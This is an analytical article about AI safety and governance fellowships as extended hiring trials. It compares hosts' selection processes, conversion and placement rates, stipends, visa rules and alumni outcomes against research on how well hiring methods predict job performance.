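# AI safety and governance fellowships as extended hiring trials

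## What a months-long trial reveals that interviews and short tests do not

Fellowships in AI safety and AI governance are paid, full-time placements, usually lasting two to five months, in which a fellow works on one project under an experienced mentor. AI safety is technical research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, and AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions around those systems. Several host organizations later hire some of their fellows, so the fellowship also gives the employer months to assess a possible colleague.

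Among these host organizations are:

- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a think tank with offices in London and Washington that runs three-month fellowships in both cities.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan think tank with a three-month policy fellowship.
- The Center on Long-Term Risk is a London research group that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale in the long-term future, and it takes summer fellows for eight weeks.
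- Rethink Priorities is a research organization with a remote staff in many countries, and it has recruited AI policy researchers.
- Constellation is a research center in Berkeley that runs the five-month Astra Fellowship, with mentors from many other organizations.
- Redwood Research does technical AI safety research and points would-be fellows to Astra and to MATS, another mentorship program.
- METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it has worked with Astra fellows.

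### Fellowships, trials and tests

A work trial is a period of real, paid work after which an employer decides whether to make a job offer. A work test is an hours-long task, set during an application, that imitates the job. When METR hires directly, it gives applicants take-home work tests, then an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days. An older METR advertisement, *Research Assistant*, describes a first task that often takes less than an hour and a final trial of a few weeks. Applicants to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* who reach the third stage are paid £350 for a research test of around eight hours.

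Fellowships most closely resemble internships. Interns are mostly students, and they mostly do work the employer has already planned. Fellows are often further along in their careers (GovAI's cohorts have included senior government officials and academics), and many choose their own project. But in IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, most fellows join a workstream their supervisor has already started.

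A probation period begins after the job offer. The employee stays unless somebody acts, whereas a fellow leaves unless somebody acts.

In an openly declared trial, everyone knows that the aim is a job offer. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, comes close to this. Most of its team first came as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, so that both sides could check the fit. ARC also considers direct applicants for permanent posts, but sets "significantly higher requirements" for them. The fellowship hosts are less explicit. IAPS calls its fellowship a talent development program. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* announcement gives fellows' career development as the main purpose. But for the 2026 round the center especially wanted people considering a move into its field, "whether to assess their fit or explore potential employment" there, so the fellowship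 is a trial for at least some fellows.

A fellowship's conversion rate, the share of a cohort that the host itself hires, is easy to confuse with its placement rate, the share who find work anywhere in the field. In an advertisement for its own fellows program, the AI developer Anthropic reports that over 40% of its first cohort joined the company full-time, which is a conversion rate. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* gives a placement rate of over 80%, which counts everyone from the first cohort now in a full-time AI safety role at any employer. A host could have a placement rate near 100% without hiring any of its fellows. Neither rate shows what the same people would have done without the fellowship.

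### The employer's problem

A research organization often cannot describe a junior researcher's job in advance. Someone has to decide which question about, say, chip export controls deserves three months of work, and there is no known right answer to check that choice against. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser 2019) describes this difficulty at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Much of the work was new to the grantmaker, so it had no finished examples to show candidates and was still learning what good work would look like.

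Hiring the wrong person can greatly reduce how much work gets done. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) puts the standard deviation of output in managerial and professional jobs at 48% of the average, so someone at the 84th percentile produces about one and a half times as much as an average colleague. That figure comes from jobs where researchers could measure output, which is hard to do for policy papers, but there is little reason to think that the people who write them vary less. In a small team, a weak hire also takes up the time of whoever has to fix their drafts.

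Applications reveal only part of what an employer wants to know. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* includes openness to feedback and the ability to prioritize between research directions in its selection criteria. GovAI has to infer both from a written submission, an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, a paid work test and an interview. But in a work test, the employer usually sets the question, the candidate seldom has to revise after criticism, and the task is over within a day or so.

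GovAI fellows spend two weeks exploring which project would be most valuable and ten weeks carrying it out, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* job advertisement. A mentor who meets a fellow every week sees which questions the fellow drops and why, how the fellow revises a first draft after tough comments, and whether the paper is finished by week twelve.

### What hiring research has measured

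Psychologists judge a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores on the method and their later job performance. A validity of zero is no better than choosing at random, and a validity of one is perfect prediction. These studies usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings. Schmidt and Hunter summarized 85 years of this research, and their estimates were the standard ones for two decades. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the evidence and lowered most of the estimates.

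| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (set questions, set scoring) | .51 | .42 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |
| Work sample (a hands-on simulation of the job) | .54 | .33 |
| Job tryout | .44 | none, for lack of usable evidence |

Much of the dispute concerns a correction for "range restriction". People a firm has already hired differ less from one another than applicants do, which lowers any correlation measured among them, so analysts scale the raw figure up. For structured interviews, the raw correlation behind the 1998 estimate was .28. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to .37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51.

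That last step corrected too much. The correction factors generally came from studies that tested applicants, where restriction can be severe. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80% of the studies being corrected tested existing staff. Employers had almost never chosen those staff by the method under study, so restriction among them was usually slight. Without the inflated correction, and with a newer set of interview studies added, the estimate for structured interviews is .42. The estimate for work samples fell mainly because a newer analysis of 54 studies replaced a 1974 review. Some psychologists reject the revision and argue that it now corrects too little.

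The figures in the table are averages across very different employers. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues estimate that the range covering 80% of settings starts at .18, so a given organization's interview may be much weaker than the average.

The estimate most relevant to fellowships, a validity of .44 for job tryouts, is also the least well supported. In the tryout Schmidt and Hunter described, a firm hires people with minimal screening, watches them for six to eight months and dismisses those who fall short. The figure goes back to a 1972 technical report on the petroleum industry. Sackett and colleagues could find nothing about the procedure beyond the average validity, and left it out of their ranking. That leaves no trustworthy estimate of how well months of observed work predict later performance, either in general or for researchers.

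Research on hiring methods indirectly supports long trials. The methods that now best predict job performance are mostly specific to the job, such as structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples. Sackett and colleagues take this as evidence that sampling the behavior a job requires works better than measuring general traits. A fellowship is about as large a sample of research behavior as an employer can get before hiring. Still, work samples have a correlation of only .33 with job performance, so a trial that resembles the job won't necessarily predict performance well.

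Schmidt and Hunter also noticed that supervisors in tryouts dislike dismissing marginal performers, and that many gradually lower the standard to avoid it. A fellowship should suffer less from this problem because the contract ends automatically, so the mentor has to argue for hiring a fellow rather than for dismissing one.

### A worked example

A calculation shows why an employer might want the extra months anyway, though all its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that scores and performance are normally distributed, that an application score correlates 0.4 with performance, and that the host admits the top 1% of applicants. The 1% is plausible, since GovAI reports an acceptance rate of 0.5% in London, with nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, and its *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* advertisement gives 0.2% for Washington.

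1. The top 1% have an average score 2.67 standard deviations above the pool's. Multiplying by 0.4 puts their average performance about 1.07 standard deviations above the pool's.
2. The score accounts for only 16% of the variance in performance (0.4 squared). Admission removes about 90% of the variance in scores, and with it about 14% of the variance in performance. The other 86% remains, so the standard deviation of performance among fellows is still 0.93 of what it was in the pool.
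3. The host cannot sort the fellows with the score it already has. They all scored nearly the same, and within the group the correlation between score and performance drops to about 0.13.

The fellows are far better than the average applicant, then, but they differ from one another almost as much as the applicants did.

Suppose the host watches ten of them and hires the one it rates highest. The top-rated of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the group's mean rating, so the expected gain over picking a fellow at random is 1.54 × 0.93 × the correlation between rating and performance within the group. If the trial rating correlates 0.7 with performance, the gain is about 1.0 standard deviation of performance in the original pool. If the correlation is 0.4, roughly what a new structured interview might achieve, the gain is about 0.57. At Schmidt and Hunter's 48% of average output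 per standard deviation, the difference between the two gains is worth about a fifth of an average worker's output for every year the new hire stays.

The argument depends mostly on the correlation of 0.7, which is optimistic. In complex jobs, two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate only 0.48 on average, according to earlier research that Sackett and colleagues cite. On the usual statistical model, a single supervisor's rating can correlate at most about 0.69 (the square root of 0.48) with the performance that both are trying to judge. So 0.7 is about the highest correlation one mentor's rating could reach, even if the job is just like the fellowship. With the old tryout figure of 0.44, the gain falls to 0.63, barely more than the interview offers and at many times the cost. The gain per hire also depends on how many people the host hires. With a correlation of 0.7, a host that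 takes the best three of ten gains about 0.69 per hire.

The case for using a long trial to select people therefore depends on the mentor's judgment being much more accurate than a good interview. That is plausible because the mentor sees much more of each fellow, but nobody has measured it for these fellowships.

### Open Philanthropy's declared trial

The best-documented long hiring trial in this community began in 2018, when Open Philanthropy advertised for generalist research analysts. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests and usually an interview. According to Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a three-month in-person trial, and 12 began one that September. They received a salary, health insurance and help with housing and moving. Anyone who got no offer at the end was due three months' severance pay.

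Nearly every trialist worked on the same large project, an evaluation of the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare program. Each also did at least one project closer to their likely specialty. Open Philanthropy hired four of the twelve trialists. It hired a fifth applicant without a trial because their work tests were outstanding.

Even after all that screening, the assessors usually could not judge well who would fit until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that even a better process would let them do so much sooner than four to six weeks in. The work tests were part of the problem. Open Philanthropy borrowed some from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over years. These seemed fair and reliable but less relevant to the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was more relevant, but may have favored people who already knew certain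 ideas.

A "good read" describes how certain the assessors felt, which is different from how accurately they predicted job performance. The eight people who got no offer never did the job, so nobody can check whether the assessors judged them correctly. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the candidates Open Philanthropy could not take on might excel there later, once it had defined the work better and had training materials.

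Participants told Open Philanthropy that the trial was also more stressful than the organizers had realized. They were unsure how the assessors would judge them because they lacked training materials and examples of finished work, and some of the tasks were frustrating and revealed little. Muehlhauser concluded that Open Philanthropy was unlikely to run another trial on that scale anytime soon, and expected it to try out far fewer people, each with a more individual program.

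The field had also narrowed long before the trial began, through how applicants heard of the job. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard of it through multiple sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, as had at least 10 of the 17 people invited to the trial and at least 2 of the 5 hires. None of the 58 came from cold outreach. Grading the work tests blind could not correct for this, because it did not affect who applied.

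If it takes about two months to judge someone, the length of a fellowship matters a good deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fellowship lasts eight weeks, so it ends at about the point where Open Philanthropy's assessors began to feel sure. The GovAI and IAPS fellowships run a month longer, and Astra runs three months longer. IAPS also lets fellows apply to stay on, and more than half of a recent cohort did so, for 4 to 12 weeks. But the two-month figure comes from one employer that was watching twelve people at once in a job it had not yet fully defined. A mentor with one fellow and one project may need less time.

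### When the trial is also a training program

Open Philanthropy's trialists knew that their three months were a hiring trial, whereas most fellows join a program that offers training. This changes what the host can learn about them.

Fellows work with a lot of help. At GovAI, supervisors give feedback on the work, while separate research managers meet fellows weekly and keep them to their goals and timelines. IAPS provides weekly coaching on project management and productivity. A good final report shows what a fellow can do with that support, but a staff researcher may get much less of it. The mentor does see how fast the fellow improves, which no work test can capture. For a junior post, that may matter more than the fellow's ability on arrival.

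Assessing fellows also conflicts with training them. Fellows who hope for a job have reasons to hide confusion and pick safer projects, even though they would learn more by admitting confusion early and trying a project that might fail. The more a fellowship feels like an audition, the less the mentor sees of how the person ordinarily works. GovAI's split between supervisors and research managers may help a little, since it gives fellows someone to talk to besides the main critic of their drafts.

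Fellows are also harder to compare. Open Philanthropy's assessors could compare a dozen attempts at the same problem, but fellows mostly work on different problems, so a strong researcher with an intractable question can look worse than a steady one with an easy question. A fellowship also need not end with a judgment of every fellow. A fellow who leaves without an offer may have disappointed the mentor, but may equally have wanted to work in government or have finished when the host had no vacancy.

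A mentor's organization sometimes learns more about a fellow than the host does. GovAI and IAPS both draw some of their mentors from outside, and their own staff see less of those fellows' week-to-week work. Outside mentorship is the normal arrangement in Astra. Constellation runs the program, but when a Redwood researcher mentors a fellow for five months, Redwood finds out whether it wants to hire that person.

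## How fellows become staff at each host

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk has the clearest record of hiring its own fellows. It has run a summer fellowship every year since 2020, and most of the researchers it hired over the last four years had been summer fellows first.

In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk took applications for permanent research posts through the same link as the fellowship. People who were not thinking of moving into its field could still apply to be fellows, but the center warned that the bar for them would probably be higher. Selection took two months, from a deadline on March 22 to final decisions by May 22, and had four stages:

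1. A short form, which takes as little as five minutes if the applicant skips the optional questions.
2. Written answers to longer questions, which take one to three hours.
3. The paid research test of around eight hours.
4. A video interview. Candidates for empirical work, which here means experiments on AI models, present their test results in it.

Before the summer starts, the center has seen about a day's worth of a fellow's work and has questioned some fellows about it by video call. Many employers would make a job offer at that point, but the center adds an eight-week fellowship, normally in its London office. One of its own researchers usually supervises, though outside experts sometimes do. Fellows on the empirical side can also join a project that a staff researcher is already running, which makes their work very similar to the job itself.

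Some past fellows started what became their main project more than a month into the eight-week program, which left their supervisors less than four weeks to watch them carry it out. The center accepts this because it often wants fellows to learn and experiment rather than produce polished work. In these cases, supervisors get more evidence of how a fellow looks for a question than of whether they can finish answering it.

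The fellows the center later hired full-time include Nicolas Macé, Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke. Tan used the fellowship to develop the work that became inoculation prompting, a technique for training language models, so the center could watch him do a substantial piece of research before it made an offer. Warncke had never seriously engaged with the center's subject before the fellowship, and a direct hiring round might well have missed a candidate like that.

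None of this gives a conversion rate, the share of fellows the host later hired. The center's statement is about the share of its hires who had been fellows, which can be very different. Suppose a hypothetical host takes eight fellows a year for four years and hires five researchers, three of them former fellows. Most of its hires were fellows, but it hired only 3 of its 32 fellows, or about 9%. Three of the seven past fellows the center profiles joined its staff, but this is weak evidence of the rate because the center chose whom to feature.

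Two of the other four received grants from the CLR Fund, the center's grantmaking fund, for self-study or community building. A host with a fund can keep supporting a promising person without hiring them.

### GovAI's three posts

GovAI has three research posts that look like successive stages. A Seasonal Fellow stays for three months. A Research Scholar has a one-year visiting position that GovAI does not renew. A Research Fellow, despite the title, is on staff with a renewable two-year contract.

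Entry-level fellowships have become very hard to get. The figures below come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Applications | Seasonal Fellows | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | about 24 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |

The 2023 number of fellows is calculated from GovAI's statement that 36 was a 50% increase. For 2025, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, gave the number as 74 in the report's opening letter, which would make the rate 0.41%. The main text has 81, which matches the 125% growth GovAI reports for that year. All these rates are rough because fellows who start in January applied the year before.

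GovAI also noticed more mid-career and late-career professionals among its applicants in 2024, so the fall in the admission rate probably understates how much harder it became to get in.

GovAI relied more on outside supervisors as the program grew, so its own researchers closely observe a smaller share of the fellows. In *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, GovAI encourages fellows to discuss their next steps with its team and network but mentions no route from the fellowship to a staff job.

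A fellow who wants to become a Scholar apparently has to apply like anyone else. GovAI's *Research Scholar* advertisement describes a written application, an abstract reasoning assessment, a paid work test (two for some workstreams), then two interviews and reference checks. The fellow went through nearly the same sequence to get the fellowship. Research Fellow candidates use the same application form as Scholar candidates, and GovAI may also ask them for a detailed plan of their first two years.

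What GovAI staff learn about a fellow during the fellowship can still reach the people who make hiring decisions. According to GovAI's 2025 *Research Fellow* call, Research Fellows supervise Summer and Winter Fellows. Another version of the advertisement adds that Research Fellows may help assess candidates for the Scholar and Research Fellow posts. A supervisor could therefore assess a former fellow's job application, or at least work near whoever does. GovAI also describes recommendations from its network as one of its best routes to strong candidates, and a fellow's supervisor is well placed to make one.

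#### Who has moved up

The step from Scholar to Research Fellow does work like a ladder. In 2025 GovAI offered more permanent posts as Research Fellows to three former Scholars: Matthew van der Merwe, Sophie Williams and John Halstead. Halstead then took over the threat modeling team, which studies how people might use AI to cause serious harm, and GovAI's *Team* page now lists him as Director of Research. Zaheed Kara, who arrived as a Scholar in 2025, is a Research Fellow as well. That makes three former Scholars among the four people who currently hold the title. Alan Chan, whom ERA's *2024 Mentors* describes as a GovAI Scholar, is now a Senior Research Fellow. (ERA is a fellowship program based in Cambridge.)

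At GovAI, the Scholar year is the long trial that most visibly leads to a research job. It lasts four times as long as the seasonal fellowship and comes with a full salary.

There is much less evidence of people moving from Seasonal Fellow to Scholar. GovAI named 11 new Scholars in 2025. Its staff profiles of six of them, Aidan Homewood, Liam Patell, Zaheed Kara, John Lidiard, Tom Reed and Amelia Michael, do not mention a Seasonal Fellowship. Neither do its profiles of Sophie Williams, an earlier Scholar, or of Jake Steckler and Michela Barbieri, who are Scholars now. Short profiles can easily omit a three-month fellowship, and these nine are only some of the people who have been Scholars. But most of the nine had enough other experience to explain their appointment without a fellowship. Michael had worked at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, Reed had helped the UK AI Security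 Institute test frontier models, and Steckler had been a legislative fellow in the US Senate.

Some Scholars had been fellows elsewhere. Homewood was a fellow at Pivotal Research, and Patell at the AI Futures Project and Convergence Analysis. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, Claire Dennis went from an ERA fellowship to the UN and the US government, and later became a GovAI Scholar. At least for the Scholar post, GovAI may have benefited from other organizations' trials about as often as from its own.

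Only a small share of GovAI's Seasonal Fellows can also move up to Scholar. GovAI had 81 fellows in 2025 and took on 11 new Scholars, so at most about 14% of that year's fellows could have become Scholars. For 2026 it planned for around 100 fellows and 18 to 20 Scholars, some of whom were already in the role, so the maximum is still below 20%.

GovAI's Seasonal Fellows can also join the staff in non-research roles. Michael Bennett, according to his GovAI profile, spent a decade as a political philosopher, was a Winter Fellow in early 2026, and is now a Research Manager on the team that runs the UK fellowships. The fellowship was close to an ideal trial for that job, since he had just been a fellow himself.

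More such cases may follow soon. In 2026 GovAI piloted an Applied Track in its London summer fellowship for people with experience in areas such as operations, communications and program management. GovAI started the track to meet a shortage across the field, but it has also been hiring for many of the same roles itself, and now has five research managers.

### IAPS

Applicants to IAPS submit a written application. Those who pass do a written task and a short pre-recorded interview, and finalists have a live interview. IAPS expected to choose up to 45 fellows for spring 2027. After selection, it tries to match each fellow with a mentor, considering the fellow's preferences, but the mentor has the final say.

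Because most fellows join their mentor's existing work, mentors have reason to use that veto as they would when hiring a junior colleague. Each fellow meets the mentor and an IAPS manager every week and presents the project in the last week. But the mentor may well work outside IAPS. Of the four mentors that IAPS features from its 2026 cohort, two work at IAPS, one at RAND (a large American research organization) and one at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit.

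IAPS lists itself among the employers that alumni have joined full-time, and gives Dave Banerjee as an example. As a fellow, Banerjee wrote a report on AI integrity, which means protecting AI systems from tampering, hidden backdoors and secret loyalties. He is now a researcher on the IAPS compute policy team and still works on the subject. The team's research lead, Onni Aarne, is one of the two IAPS mentors just mentioned, so a fellow at IAPS can work directly for a possible future manager.

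Banerjee had also been through GovAI's summer fellowship and two training programs, ARENA and SPAR, before joining IAPS. Others have followed part of this route. Jamie Bernardi finished a GovAI Winter Fellowship in 2024 and became an IAPS fellow the same year. Calvin Duff, a former British diplomat, also came from a GovAI Winter Fellowship, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. When IAPS admits these fellows, another organization has already observed them for three months. A fellow can therefore go through two or more trials to get one job, which makes it hard to say which host identified Banerjee.

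A host may hire few of its own fellows. Twelve people completed the first IAPS fellowship in 2024, and none had taken a full-time post there according to the outcomes IAPS published afterwards. One, Christopher Covino, became a part-time adviser while continuing to work at the US government's cybersecurity agency. Another, Sumaya Nur Adan, kept collaborating with IAPS on a project. A third, Vinay Hiremath, accepted a position at GovAI.

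The Future Society gained more staff from that cohort than IAPS did. Amin Oueslati, Jonathan Schmidt and Tereza Zoumpalova all spent their fellowships on its projects, two of them on drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and one on preparations for the Paris AI summit. All three then joined its staff, in Berlin, Brussels and Paris, and seem to have continued much the same work. Three people are too few to estimate a hiring rate, and The Future Society may have needed staff for the code of practice at the time. Still, this is good evidence that the organization supervising a fellow's work is the one most likely to hire them.

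IAPS currently has no open positions, so even a fellow whose mentor would like to keep them may have to look for a job elsewhere.

### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities admitted 11 of about 665 applicants to its 2021 fellowship, or about 1.7%, so it was selective well before applications surged at GovAI. The program's stated aims did not include hiring, and these figures do not show how many of the 11 fellows it kept as staff. Even if they did, a 2021 cohort would be weak evidence about how the organization recruits now.

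Renan Araujo, who leads the fellowship at IAPS, brought experience from Rethink Priorities, where he was a research manager for AI and emerging technologies.

### Astra, Redwood Research and METR

The arrangement that The Future Society had with IAPS is the norm in Constellation's Astra Fellowship, whose mentors come from Redwood Research, METR and other organizations. A fellow's most likely employer is therefore often the mentor's organization rather than Constellation.

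A small research group can observe a fellow for five months without setting up its own fellowship. If the group has no vacancy, or the fellow turns out to suit another kind of work, the mentor can tell other employers what the fellow is like, so one placement may inform several hiring decisions. But those employers get the information secondhand, and a mentor who hopes to hire a fellow has little reason to recommend them to other employers.

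Constellation's placement rate of over 80% for the first cohort does not show how often any one employer hires fellows. If eight of ten fellows found AI safety jobs, spread evenly over four organizations, the placement rate would be 80%, but each employer would have hired only two fellows. The real cohort may have been more or less concentrated than that. The rate supports the claim that Astra leads to jobs in the field, but it does not show how many fellows went to Redwood or METR, or whether either organization uses Astra as a main source of staff.

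The figure also covers only Astra, not Constellation's separate Visiting Fellowship.

### Anthropic's conversion rates

Anthropic has reported that over 40% of its first cohort of fellows joined its staff, and later that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts did. If both figures are close to the actual rates, later cohorts converted less often than the first, but both figures are minimums, so the rate may not have fallen. Anthropic also tells applicants that it does not guarantee full-time offers.

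These rates count only fellows who joined, so they exclude any who turned down an offer. They also depend on how many people the host can hire. GovAI would have needed about 32 new posts to hire 40% of its 2025 fellows, and its entire full-time staff at the end of that year, including visiting researchers, was 40 people.

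## What the trial costs fellows and what happens to those not hired

A host that takes in 80 fellows and has a dozen vacancies will send most of the fellows away, however good they are. The complaint that this is unfair goes roughly as follows:

1. The host gets months of evidence about every fellow, and usually a piece of research as well, but offers jobs to only a few.
2. To provide that evidence, fellows leave or turn down other work, and many move to another city.
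3. Fellows often decide to do this without knowing their odds of an offer, because few hosts publish a conversion rate or announce how many vacancies they expect.
4. The host therefore gets most of the benefit of the trial, while the fellows carry most of the risk.

The conclusion depends on what fellows get besides a chance at a job. Those who get no offer may still be better off if the stipend is close to what they would have earned anyway and the placement helps them elsewhere. The complaint is much stronger if the pay is poor or if other employers take the lack of an offer as a bad sign.

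### Stipends and staff salaries

GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers $21,000 for three months in Washington, plus a desk, weekday lunches and help with travel. IAPS pays Fellows $18,000 and Senior Fellows $24,000 for three months, and adds $3,000 for anyone based in Washington or London.

| Fellowship | Per month | Per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Washington | $7,000 | $84,000 |
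| IAPS, Fellow | $6,000 | $72,000 |
| IAPS, Senior Fellow | $8,000 | $96,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, London | £4,925 | £59,100 |
| Constellation's Astra, Berkeley | $8,400 | $100,800 |

The criticism that fellowships pay poorly mostly doesn't apply to IAPS. IAPS's *Institutional Resilience Researcher* advertisement gives salaries of $61,000 to $70,000 for a Research Associate, $71,000 to $100,000 for a Researcher and $101,000 to $200,000 for a Senior Researcher. Even without the city supplement, a Fellow's annual rate is just above the Research Associate range. Fellows also get access to healthcare benefits, but they miss out on smaller things. IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher* advertisement offers staff retirement benefits and support budgets of more than $10,000 a year, whereas a fellow gets $500 for professional development. The stipend is probably a large pay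 cut for the most senior people, such as Yvette Bourcicot, a former Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army.

The gap is wider at GovAI. In 2025 it advertised its Research Scholar post at £75,000 to £95,000 in London, or about $100,000 to $125,000, and its Research Fellow post at £5,000 more. Both came with health, dental and vision insurance, a 10% employer pension contribution and 33 days of paid leave, including public holidays. Counting the pension and leave, the lowest-paid Scholar gets about $485 for each day worked, while a Washington fellow gets about $350, roughly a quarter less. The two jobs are in different countries, and some of the difference reflects experience, since GovAI accepts promising undergraduates as fellows. But a mid-career fellow who could have been a Scholar gives up a significant amount of pay.

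The Center on Long-Term Risk pays about a fifth less than GovAI's lowest Scholar salary in the same city, and adds budgets for professional development, health and wellbeing. Its pay used to be much worse. When the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) recruited fellows for that summer, it was unsure of its own funding and could only promise between £1,800 and £4,000 a month to live on in London, equivalent to £21,600 to £48,000 a year.

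Astra pays the highest monthly rate, but it is in Berkeley, in the San Francisco Bay Area, where GovAI pays its own staff extra because of the cost of living. MATS (2026) pays $5,000 a month but also covers housing, meals and travel. An Astra fellow is better off financially than a MATS fellow only if those expenses come to less than $3,400 a month.

Most current fellows receive tolerable or good monthly pay, but they lose more income once the stipend stops. Someone who leaves an $84,000 job for GovAI's three-month Washington fellowship and then takes three months to find another job would earn $21,000 over that half year instead of $42,000. The search may take longer. One senior professional interviewed for the 2026 article *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Fellows can start applying during the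 fellowship, but every work test takes time from the project their mentor is judging them on.

Applicants also put in many hours before any stipend begins. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on one unsuccessful application to MATS, including 13 on forms for particular mentors. If each of the 18,000 applications for GovAI's 2025 fellowships took two hours, the total was 36,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work, for 81 places. Open hiring also takes many unpaid hours, but a fellow who later applies for a staff job often has to go through a second application process.

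### Who can accept a place

GovAI's Washington fellows must attend in person and already have the right to work in the United States, since GovAI does not sponsor visas for the program. It does sponsor UK and US visas for Scholars and Research Fellows, so a foreign researcher could be eligible for a two-year staff contract at GovAI but not for its three-month fellowship in Washington.

The other hosts are more flexible. IAPS can hire remote fellows in many countries, but it cannot provide US or UK work visas, and every fellow has to spend the first two weeks in Washington. It writes invitation letters for that trip, but fellows must arrange their own visas. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects to sponsor temporary UK visas in most cases. Constellation supports J-1 exchange visas and the work permissions attached to F-1 student visas, offers UK-based fellows a hub in London, and considers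 remote work in rare cases.

A visa does not help someone who cannot leave home for five months because of young children or a sick parent. Part-time places would help, but there are few. IAPS keeps them for exceptional candidates with day jobs or other commitments, and GovAI may arrange them for people already working in relevant jobs in Washington. GovAI also invites people to ask for an accommodation if the pay is a barrier.

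An eight-week summer program suits students best. Lewis Hammond and Francis Rhys Ward both returned to their doctorates after their fellowships at the Center on Long-Term Risk, so going without a job offer did them little harm. An employee with a mortgage would have to resign or negotiate leave. *New talent is coming* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, at least three of whom had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three others could afford the move but knew people who could not. Much of the discussion was about unpaid or low-paid entry work. A proper stipend is a large improvement on that, but savings still matter for the months before and after the fellowship.

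Fellowships can also admit people whom ordinary hiring would exclude. In its 2023 call, the Center on Long-Term Risk required no particular qualifications, and its past fellows include people who were still in high school. GovAI's fellowship in Washington has no strict degree requirement. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, found that employers trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. In a three-month fellowship, a newcomer who knows nobody in the field can earn such an endorsement, which is hard to get any other way.

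Only admitted fellows get that benefit. IAPS looks for "demonstrated interest and fluency" in its AI topics, which applicants usually have to develop in their own time.

### What fellows do next

Most fellows seem to stay in or near the field, although the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, which in GovAI's count include AI safety more broadly, so some of them may be doing what they wanted. GovAI does not separate its own hires from those of other employers, but few of its Scholars appear to have been Seasonal Fellows, so most of the 60% probably work elsewhere. The figure can only cover people who finished at least a year earlier, when the cohorts were smaller, so it cannot yet show whether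 most of the 81 fellows of 2025 have found longer-term roles in the field.

In GovAI's earlier alumni survey, respondents estimated that the fellowship had, on average, sped up their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Many gave much of the credit to the people they had met. It is very hard to estimate how one's career would have gone without the fellowship. Respondents also had reasons to answer favorably. One of the career changers in *New talent is coming* held back criticism of an organization because it was also a reference and was close to other possible employers.

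Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and IAPS. After their fellowship, 72 of them (11.1%) did another one. The share was 20.2% at ERA, 10.2% at GovAI and 6.9% at MATS. Clay thought this was inefficient, since none of the nine programs is designed to be much more senior than the rest. A commenter replied that changing careers may simply take some people six months rather than three. Both could be right, since some fellows may learn a new skill from a second fellowship and others may take one because they have no job offer.

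By Clay's estimate, about 80% were still working in AI safety. That is higher than GovAI's 60%, but GovAI counts only longer-term jobs, and only in AI governance. Clay's 80% is also much rougher:

- The data cover only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field has less reason to list it.
- Clay used AI tools to extract the data and then judged, without a formal definition, who worked in AI safety.
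- Some of the 647 were still in their fellowships. This also makes the 11.1% too low as an estimate of how many will eventually do another one.
- There is no comparison group, so the dataset cannot show how many would have entered the field anyway.

Clay acknowledged most of these problems and asked for help with the last.

### Comparing fellows with finalists

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), a study of American public-sector fellowships, shows how to make the missing comparison. It followed 2,141 people who had either been fellows in one of four programs or reached the last stage of selection without getting a placement. The largest and best-known program, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, placed people with graduate degrees in federal agencies. The researchers matched the applicants to public employment profiles, which covered up to ten years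 before they applied and nine years after.

The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much the rate of government employment changed among fellows and among finalists, rather than just the rates afterwards. If fellows had always been, say, five percentage points more likely to hold government jobs, the method subtracts those five points. It cannot remove a difference that would have appeared later even without the fellowship, as might happen if an agency picked the finalist who seemed most set on a government career.

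In the year after the program, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows were no more likely to be employed overall, so the programs changed where people worked. Even so, 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards.

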